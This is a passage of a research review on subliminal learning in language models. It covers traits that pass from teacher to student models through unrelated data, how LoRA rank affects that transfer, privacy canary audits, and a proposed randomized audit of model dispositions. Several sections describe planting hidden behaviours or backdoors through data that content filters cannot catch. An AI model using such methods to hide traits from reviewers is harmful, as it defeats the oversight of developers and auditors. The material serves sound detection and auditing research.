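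The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for frogs and rabbits did not pass to the student, and the matching directions did not make the original model favour those animals either. Feng and colleagues got both preferences to pass strongly in the same model by using different training settings. Hadley and Gultepe found the teacher's direction in students when they had created the preference by adding that direction to the teacher, but not when they had created it with an instruction.

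### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, the low-cost method most researchers had used to train their students. LoRA's add-on to each large table of parameters W is the product of two much smaller tables:

new W = W + (α/r) · B · A

B has r columns, A has r rows, and the constant α scales the change. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can have. Nief and colleagues trained students at different ranks and measured how often the students named the teacher's favourite animal.

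| Rank | Cat | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters directly. It also depended on the surrounding text. Every training example began with Qwen's standard instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". When Nief and colleagues left that instruction out of the test, the rank-64 student's rate for owls fell from 21.4% to 1.0%. Applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

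Feng and colleagues replied in November that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng's group tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. But full fine-tuning worked with more data, and a student fully fine-tuned on a million sequences from an owl-loving teacher named owls 86% of the time.

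Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable parameters can memorise individual sequences instead of learning the shift that produced them. Memorising gets harder as the number of different sequences grows, or when training penalises large changes to the parameters. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student never named cats, but it did so about 80% of the time when training included such a penalty. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences 40 times helped much less than adding new ones. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that a different penalty, which keeps a student's predictions close to the original model's early in training, substantially reduced the transfer.

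The reply shows that the effect doesn't require LoRA, but it supports the view that the effect is fragile. Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. When they chose the rate at which the student best predicted new number sequences, as a developer might, preferences for owls and dogs barely passed on at any rank. If one student trained on a dataset shows no trait, a developer can't conclude that the dataset is harmless, since a student trained differently on the same data might show one.

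### What the student takes on

A student model may acquire the topic of a preference without the preference itself. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. Students of the cat-haters named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-lovers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). But students named the colour crimson as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. A changed answer to one favourite-animal question is therefore weak evidence that the teacher has passed on a value.

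A student may also pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 colours, animals or cities to favour, then measured how much the probability of each of the 30 rose in the student. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75.3% of 900 cases, compared with about 97% expected by chance with 30 candidates. The favourite therefore came top far more often than chance would predict, but a test that scored only the favourite would still miss much of the change.

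Models can also pass on more complicated behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, again using the teacher's probabilities. The sequences contained no names or French, but the student answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question contained a female name and never when it contained a male name.

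The teacher doesn't even have to write the data. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, a model with an instruction such as "You really love owls" only chooses among existing pairs of answers. Each pair has a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b to the same question q, and gets the score

w = [log P(a | q, owls) − log P(b | q, owls)] − [log P(a | q) − log P(b | q)]

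where "owls" means that the model has the instruction. The score is high if the instruction makes the model lean further towards the preferred answer. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can make a student write about owls. The cause is the rule that selected the pairs, and nobody could find it by reading one pair at a time.

### Faint traces in the text a model writes

Privacy auditors face the same problem when a company trains a model on private records and publishes only text the model writes. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews, news articles or sentence pairs. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each model, and each canary had a 50% chance of being included in the training data. The model then wrote as many new records as the original data contained.

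To look for a canary's influence, they counted pairs of neighbouring words in the new text. The estimated probability that word v follows word u is

P(v | u) = (count of "u v" + 1) / (count of u + V)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along the canary gives its score, which they divided by its average score in text from four reference models. The table shows the AUC for canaries included 12 times, using either the model itself or only the text it wrote.

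| Canary | Reviews, from the model | Reviews, from its text | News, from the model | News, from its text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual text | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.996 | 0.654 |

The model memorised the unusual canaries almost perfectly, yet they left less trace in its writing than ordinary records did. A model asked for a film review rarely produces strange text, so the canaries it memorised have little effect on its output. Canaries had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the text as from the model. As Meeus and colleagues made the canaries stranger, detection from the model kept improving while detection from the text fell towards guessing.

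Their remedy was a canary with an ordinary opening, taken from a real record, and an unusual ending. The opening resembles text the model is likely to write, and the ending gives the model something distinctive to memorise. They included each canary 16 times and kept its overall perplexity at about 31, so a longer ordinary opening required a stranger ending. The table gives the AUC from the text alone.

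| Ordinary words at the start | Film reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| All | 0.741 | 0.676 |

The mixed canaries did best in both datasets, but only by a modest margin. With about 500 canaries included and 500 left out, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, so the gap between 0.760 and 0.741 could be due to chance. The improvement over canaries with no ordinary opening is clear for reviews but not for news.

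The traces were small increases in shared word pairs, not copied passages. For film reviews, about 29.6 of the word pairs in a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the new text if the model had trained on the canary, compared with 28.0 if it had not. Runs of eight words from a canary almost never appeared in either case, so someone searching the published text for leaked passages would probably find none.

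Differentially private training at ε = 8 lowered the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.52. The privacy guarantee also covers anything made from the model, including any amount of text it writes and any student trained on that text. But this test used the unusual canaries, whose AUC was only 0.53 to 0.65 without private training, so there was little leakage to remove. Each canary also appeared 12 times, which raises ε to 96 under group privacy, so the proved guarantee can't explain why the canaries became undetectable.

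### Gathering the traces with a second model

If a canary slightly changes thousands of synthetic records, an auditor could train another model on those records to add up the changes. Mitchell and colleagues tried this with their Enron emails. They put 3,000 canaries into the training data and kept 3,000 similar ones out, then had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails. Next they fine-tuned a new copy of the original model on these emails. Each canary's score was

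log P(canary | second model) − log P(canary | original model)

Some canaries are more probable from the start, and the subtraction corrects for this. The table gives the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, with ten copies of each canary in the original training data.

| Canary | Counting word pairs | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Odd emails generated at temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
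| Real opening, unlikely ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Real emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The second model revealed many canaries that word counts barely detected. It could also complete some canaries from their openings, although it was trained only on synthetic emails. The comparison is slightly unfair to word counts because Mitchell and colleagues used them without the reference models that Meeus and colleagues had used.

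The method also needs many copies of each canary. Ten copies of 3,000 canaries made up 6.4% of the training emails, and with three copies the second model's true positive rate was below 3% for every kind of canary tested. The published pseudo-code lists the canaries among the second model's training data, which would make the test circular, while the text describes training on synthetic emails alone. The weak results support the text's version, because training directly on the canaries would probably have produced a much higher true positive rate.

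Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the effect may be related to subliminal learning. The setup is the same, with the audited model as the teacher and the second model as a student built from the same starting model. Feng and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a second model from another family, or one trained with different settings, could miss traces that this one found.

### Searching the data or assigning it at random

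Searching by content means looking for training examples that mention a behaviour, resemble it or seem suspicious to a reader. Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues searched the number sequences this way, by asking language models to judge them and by showing a model many examples at once, but neither method revealed the trait. *Winter Soldier* had already shown that a model can learn a secret response from planted texts that don't contain it.

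Some traits that seem hidden leave readable hints in the data. In one experiment, a teacher model that favoured Catholicism answered everyday questions, and a language model removed every answer it flagged as referring to Catholicism. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers still used words such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new data and filtered it with a different model, a student model trained on that data named Catholicism about half as often as before. Better filtering can therefore reduce the effect, but finding no hints doesn't show that the data has no influence.

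Methods that look inside the models also have limits. Hadley and Gultepe could detect a trait from the gradients of the number sequences only when they had created it by directly altering the teacher's internal activity. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the changes in the student's parameters, but this method doesn't show which of several datasets the trait came from.

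Random assignment can show whether a teacher model's text passes a trait to the models trained on it. Suppose a developer uses text from six teachers and plans ten small training runs. For each teacher, the developer randomly picks five runs to include its text. If the models trained on one teacher's text flatter users more than the other models do, the difference came from either that text or chance. The developer doesn't need to know whether the influence came through words, the order of numbers or the choice of examples, because only the random draw decided which runs included the text.

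The same ten runs can test all six teachers. With five runs in each group, the lowest p-value a permutation test can give for one teacher is 1/252, or 2.4% after multiplying by six to correct for testing six teachers. With eight runs in total, the corrected minimum would be 8.6%, above the usual 5% threshold. Each teacher should also write new text for each run. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the results depended much more on which numbers the teacher wrote than on the randomness of the student's training, so reusing one batch of text would hide most of the uncertainty.

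Such an experiment identifies a trait's source only for the training method used. Ten LoRA runs could reveal an influence that is absent from the developer's full training run, or miss one that is present. The experiment also can't detect a trait that nobody measures. But if the developer keeps the ten models and a record of which teachers' text was drawn for each, the same comparison works for a behaviour that someone notices a year later, such as a fondness for goblins. If every run included all six teachers' text, there is nothing to compare, and the developer has to train new models that leave out each source in turn.

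## What a canary audit of dispositions would look like, and where it fails

A developer who randomly assigns six teachers' text to ten training runs has to train ten models. Privacy auditors need to train only one, because they decide at random, separately for each canary, whether to include it in the training data. None of the nine kinds of planted-data experiment in the table randomized in this way to study dispositions.

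| Experiment | Planted item | Random element | Score | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets in text | A nine-digit number | Which number the text contains | The number's rank by probability | The number reached the training data |
| Backdoors in small classifiers | One to eight altered records | Training only, over hundreds of models of each kind | Share of models that pass a yes-or-no test | A lower bound on ε for one record |
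| One-run audit | Thousands of images or gradients | A coin flip for each canary | Correct guesses about the coins | A lower bound on ε from one model |
| Ten experiments in one run | Facts, maths problems, canaries, backdoors | Position in the data | A separate test for each experiment | Large effects, if the experiments don't interfere |
| Backdoors in pretraining | 100 to 500 documents with a trigger | Position in the data | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | A similar number of documents works at every data size tested |
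| Markers in rated documents | A marker linked to a response pattern | Whether a model trains on documents | The marker's effect on the pattern's probability | Training on documents leaves a trace on average |
| Bad advice | 5,900 bad answers | Starting parameters and data order | Share of misaligned answers | The dataset causes misalignment, and some parts matter more |
| Documents about AI | Millions of stories and articles | None, with one model of each kind | Choices between two options | The aligned documents very probably lowered the score |
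| Number lists from a biased teacher | 10,000 lists | The numbers the teacher writes | Share of answers that name an animal | A preference can pass through unrelated data |

The experiments with the strictest randomisation measured memorised text or a fixed response, while the experiment that came closest to measuring values trained only one model of each kind. An auditor could try to combine strict randomisation with measurement of values by flipping a coin for each trait to decide whether to include training data meant to instil it.

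### Forty traits and forty coins

The following audit is hypothetical, and its numbers are only an example.

1. An auditor chooses 40 harmless traits, such as recommending trains over planes, ending answers with a question, or praising early risers. For each trait, the auditor writes 300 documents that show it in different situations.
2. The auditor flips a coin for each set. Heads puts all 300 documents in the training data, and tails leaves them all out.
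3. The developer trains one model on the chosen sets and the ordinary data.
4. The auditor asks the model 200 questions about each trait. A judge who doesn't know the coin flips counts the answers that show the trait, and the auditor subtracts the count for the model before training.
5. The auditor guesses "in" for the 20 traits that rose most and "out" for the other 20, then checks the coins.

Three hundred documents may be too few, since Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment when 300 of 6,000 training examples were bad. The auditor would need to try several doses first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a careful way to do this. The experiment started with correct answers to 6,000 medical questions and replaced between 1% and 99% of them with harmful answers to the same questions. Each larger dose contained all the harmful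 answers in the smaller ones, so the doses differed only in how many answers were harmful.

Suppose coin flips decide which sets go into the data, and the auditor is right about 18 of the 20 traits guessed "in" and 16 of the 20 guessed "out", or 85% overall. Blind guessing would do at least this well about four times in a million.

The limit on correct guesses that Steinke and colleagues proved turns this result into a lower bound on ε. The auditor looks for the success rate p at which 34 or more correct guesses would happen 5% of the time:

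P[ Binomial(40, p) ≥ 34 ] = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.725

With δ equal to 0 and a whole set counted as one record, the bound is

ε ≥ ln(0.725/0.275) ≈ 0.97

The point estimate is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. An ε of 0.97 means that including one set can change the probability of some outcome by a factor of at least 2.6.

An audit with 40 coins can't show that ε is large, because even 40 correct guesses would give a lower bound of only 2.55. Repeating the audit with new coins helps. The bound is 0.97 for 34 correct guesses out of 40, and it would rise to 1.20 for 68 out of 80, which is the same accuracy.

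The result also doesn't show which sets worked. If 28 sets had an unmistakable effect and the other 12 had none, the auditor would get about half of those 12 right by luck, which also makes 34. To make a confident claim about one trait, such as the preference for trains, the auditor would need several training runs with and without its documents.

For most purposes, the average effect would be more useful than ε. The auditor can subtract the average rise of the traits left out from the average rise of the traits included, then repeat the calculation with the traits randomly reassigned to the two groups thousands of times, to see how often chance alone gives a difference at least as large. Banaei and colleagues ran a similar test on their matched pairs of documents. If inserting a document had no effect, the difference within each pair would be equally likely to favour either member, so they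 compared the real average with 100,000 averages calculated after randomising the signs of the differences.

### Many records as one unit

Privacy researchers already treat many records as one when they all come from the same person. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether an attacker can tell that a company fine-tuned a model on someone's writing. The attacker needs only a few samples from that person, which don't have to be in the training data, so the method resembles testing for a trait with new questions. On some datasets, the attack almost always succeeded. It worked best on people who wrote unusually, had recognisable features running through their texts, or contributed a large share of the data. The same qualities would probably make a set of trait documents easier to detect.

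*Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audits a privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's records together. The guarantee applies to Private Evolution, a method for producing artificial text that resembles users' private text without training a model on the private text. A server sends the same list of 8,192 candidate texts to many users' devices. For each private record it holds, a device votes for the five most similar candidates. The server receives only the total votes, with random noise added, and uses the candidates with the most votes to write the next list.

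Each device converts the user's votes into shares and scales them down if they exceed a fixed limit, so a user with 64 reviews can't affect the total by more than that limit. The noise is large enough to hide a contribution that big, so the proved ε applies to all 64 reviews together and the auditor doesn't divide by 64.

The auditor's canary was an invented or real user with 64 records. Aketi and colleagues replaced 64 of the candidates with texts designed to attract this user's votes, then kept the list unchanged. They simulated a million rounds with the canary among the eligible users and a million without it, and tried to use the noisy totals to tell the two sets of rounds apart. They then calculated a lower bound on ε from the test's error rates, much as Jagielski and colleagues had done for backdoors.

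The proved ε was 1.695. Canary users whose records were random strings gave bounds of about 1.1. With real users' text, the best bounds were 0.56 for restaurant and shop reviews and 0.68 for tweets. The gap between natural and artificial text varied with the choice of candidates. When the candidates were closer to users' own writing, the best bound for natural text rose to 0.93 for tweets but fell to 0.46 for reviews.

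An eligible canary took part in only 10% of rounds, which weakened the signal. If q is the chance of taking part, then

TPR − FPR = q · (TPR when the canary takes part − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

A company's data filter could weaken the 40-trait audit in the same way. If the filter silently removed 30% of the included sets, an expected accuracy of 85% would fall to about 75%.

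Aketi and colleagues could run two million rounds because each round only adds up votes. An auditor of language models can do a few training runs at most, so must plant many sets in each. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) gives another proof that independently randomised canaries avoid the weaker bound that group privacy would give.

Private Evolution also limits each user's influence, whereas ordinary training does not limit the influence of a set of documents. The 0.97 in the trait audit therefore measures influence, but there is no proven limit to compare it with. The audit could test a guarantee only if the developer had trained the model with one that covered whole sets of documents.

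### A set, never a document

A conventional canary audit measures the effect of a single record. The trait audit can't do this, because each coin flip includes or excludes 300 documents together. Dividing 0.97 by 300 gives an ε of about 0.003 per document, which is too small to be informative. The documents in a set can also replace one another, so removing any one of them might change nothing even if the set caused the whole trait.

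Estimates of a single example's influence are unstable, because the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray, 2025) defines influence as a statistical test that allows for this randomness, and reports that its method reliably finds planted examples that change the opinions an 8-billion-parameter model expresses. Such a method can suggest which documents to examine, but its scores are estimates and don't come from leaving documents out at random.

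The auditor could split each set into ten groups of 30 documents and flip a coin for each group. This would give more detail if 30 documents had a measurable effect, but the analogy with canaries fails at the level of a single document, because no such design can isolate one document's effect when it takes dozens to produce the trait. This limit matters little to a developer choosing between data suppliers or teacher models, since the audit can treat each supplier or teacher as a unit, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know which article led a model to flatter users.

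### Traits that are already there

A model that has never seen a random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking it first. A trait has no known chance level, because most models already show it to some extent. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. An auditor who ranked traits by their final rates would partly be ranking the model's preferences from before training.

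Subtracting the original model's rate is not enough, because training on almost anything can change a model's behaviour. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026, *Position*) fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unusual data. Among the model's coherent responses, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. A researcher who compared a model trained on bad advice with only the original model could wrongly attribute changes of this size to the advice being bad.

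Random assignment fixes most of this problem. The traits left out by coin flip go through the same training as the ones included, so they show how much a trait changes without its own documents. Mitchell and colleagues used held-out canaries for the same purpose. When they tested whether a model could complete canaries, they subtracted the number of held-out canaries it completed, because some endings are easy to guess from ordinary language.

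The audit could also use pairs of opposing sets of documents, such as one that favours trains and one that favours planes. As in Keinan and colleagues' version of the one-run audit, each coin flip would determine which set in a pair is included. The resulting ε would apply to replacing one set with the other, not to adding a set.

The auditor should also check in advance that each set can produce its trait. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) ran this check on datasets that can look like ordinary instructions but give a model a hidden tendency. Every dataset made its behaviour more frequent than it was in the untuned model.

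Ordinary canaries can be traced by searching for copies. Banaei and colleagues searched later training data for copies of their test documents, found 16, and excluded the affected pairs. Even with all the controls above, a trait audit can't do the same, because no search could find every passage that makes trains sound appealing. It therefore measures what 300 more documents do to an existing preference, and can't show where the preference came from.

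### Traits that move together

The lower bound on ε stays valid when traits affect one another, because the proof requires only independent coins. But related traits make the coins harder to guess. Suppose the 40 traits form 20 pairs, and the two traits in each pair are so similar that the documents for either one fully teach both. On average, the data contains no documents for either trait in five pairs, and the auditor correctly guesses "out" for both. In the other 15 pairs, the model shows both traits, and guessing "in" is right two thirds of the time.

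Even with perfect measurements, the auditor would get only 30 of the 40 guesses right on average. The bound for 30 correct guesses is 0.46, compared with 2.55 for all 40, which would be possible if the traits were unrelated. The wrong guesses would also lead the auditor to blame documents that were never in the data.

In a harmless demonstration, the auditor can solve this problem by choosing better traits. The short training test from *Train Once, Answer All* could identify sets that change one another's scores, and the auditor could replace them. Dagréou and colleagues chose image canaries in a similar way, but they leave open whether choosing canaries this way could make one-run audits as strong as audits with many runs.

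Auditing only traits that never affect each other doesn't work for the dispositions that worry developers most. Training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, matters to them because it can also make a model recommend crimes. The auditor could keep at most one of flattery, deception and harmful advice. The auditor could instead use a single coin flip to include or exclude the training sets for a group of related traits, but would then measure only their combined effect. To separate the effects, a researcher would need several models trained on different combinations of the sets.

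### Scores that depend on a judge

Computing the loss on a canary gives practically the same number each time, but deciding whether an answer is flattering or harmful takes judgement, and small choices can change the result. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in different ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model acted as the judge and whether answers exactly on the threshold counted. They also criticise many studies of emergent misalignment for using only about 50 questions.

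The judge's instructions could also bias its scores. Many studies tell the judge that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, which could encourage it to find harm. Paulo and colleagues removed that statement and found little change. Their judge's scores also correlated at about 0.9 with another model's, so judges don't always disagree as much as the range above suggests.

The prompt can affect the result far more than the judge does. Nief and colleagues trained one set of student models with an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. One of these students named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen.

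Coin flips protect the audit from false alarms here too. A biased judge who doesn't know how the coins landed will cause some wrong guesses, but can't systematically favour the included sets. This protection disappears if the auditor tries several judges and reports only the one with the best result. More questions and varied prompts would reduce the noise. Chen and colleagues avoided using a judge by measuring the probability of a fixed response, but most dispositions don't have a fixed response to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also includes repeat training runs with a different random seed, which show how much a score changes when the data stay the same.

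Better measurement can't settle whether the score measures the intended trait. The analogy with canaries fails here, because a sharp drop in the loss on a random number is itself evidence of memorisation, while a good score on questions about AI conduct may show only that the model can predict what a well-behaved AI would do. Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem in DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive. In 18% of its scenarios, the prompt lacked the facts needed to decide what was true, although the test's developers had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. Consistent judgements therefore don't guarantee that a test measures the intended trait.

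### From planted text to natural text

Planted documents can be much more effective than the natural text they stand in for. Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI systems that were about a ninth as long as the natural text about AI that their filter removed. Adding the stories lowered the rate of misaligned choices by more than twice as much as the filtering did.

The comparison is rough, because adding good examples differs from removing a mixture of good and bad ones. But multiplying the effect per planted document by the number of similar documents on the web would clearly be a mistake. The random strings used by Aketi and colleagues give a similar reason for caution, because they usually revealed much more than real users' text did.

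More natural documents would help, but it would be better to choose at random which real data to include in training. Banaei and colleagues did this with scientific papers, and a developer could do it with websites, data suppliers or teacher models. The result would apply directly to the data in question, at least for that training method.

A theme such as distrust of AI is harder to randomise because it has no fixed list of documents. A keyword filter or a classifier can produce an approximate list, but it will miss some relevant text and include some irrelevant text. For themes like this, an audit with planted documents shows how such text can affect a model, but not how much the existing text has affected it.

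### When the bound is near zero

If the auditor gets only 22 of the 40 guesses right, the lower bound on ε is zero, because blind guessing does at least this well about a third of the time. But an auditor whose true success rate was 68% would also get 22 or fewer right about once in 17 audits. That success rate corresponds to an ε of at least 0.75, so the audit could have missed a real effect of the documents.

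More coin flips would reduce the role of luck, but a success rate of exactly 50% still wouldn't show that the documents had no influence. Keinan and colleagues proved that one-run audits can miss leaks that affect few records, appear in few training runs, or depend on combinations of records. The documents may also have changed a trait the auditor didn't measure, or one that appears only after a certain prompt.

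An auditor who wants to argue that an effect is small needs an upper limit on it. The auditor can calculate one from the average difference between included and excluded traits, but not from a lower bound on ε. If the included traits rose by an average of one percentage point more than the excluded ones, with a standard error of 1.5 points, the 95% upper limit on the average effect would be about 3.5 points. This limit would apply only to the traits, questions and training method in the audit, and one of the 40 sets could still have had a much larger effect than the average.
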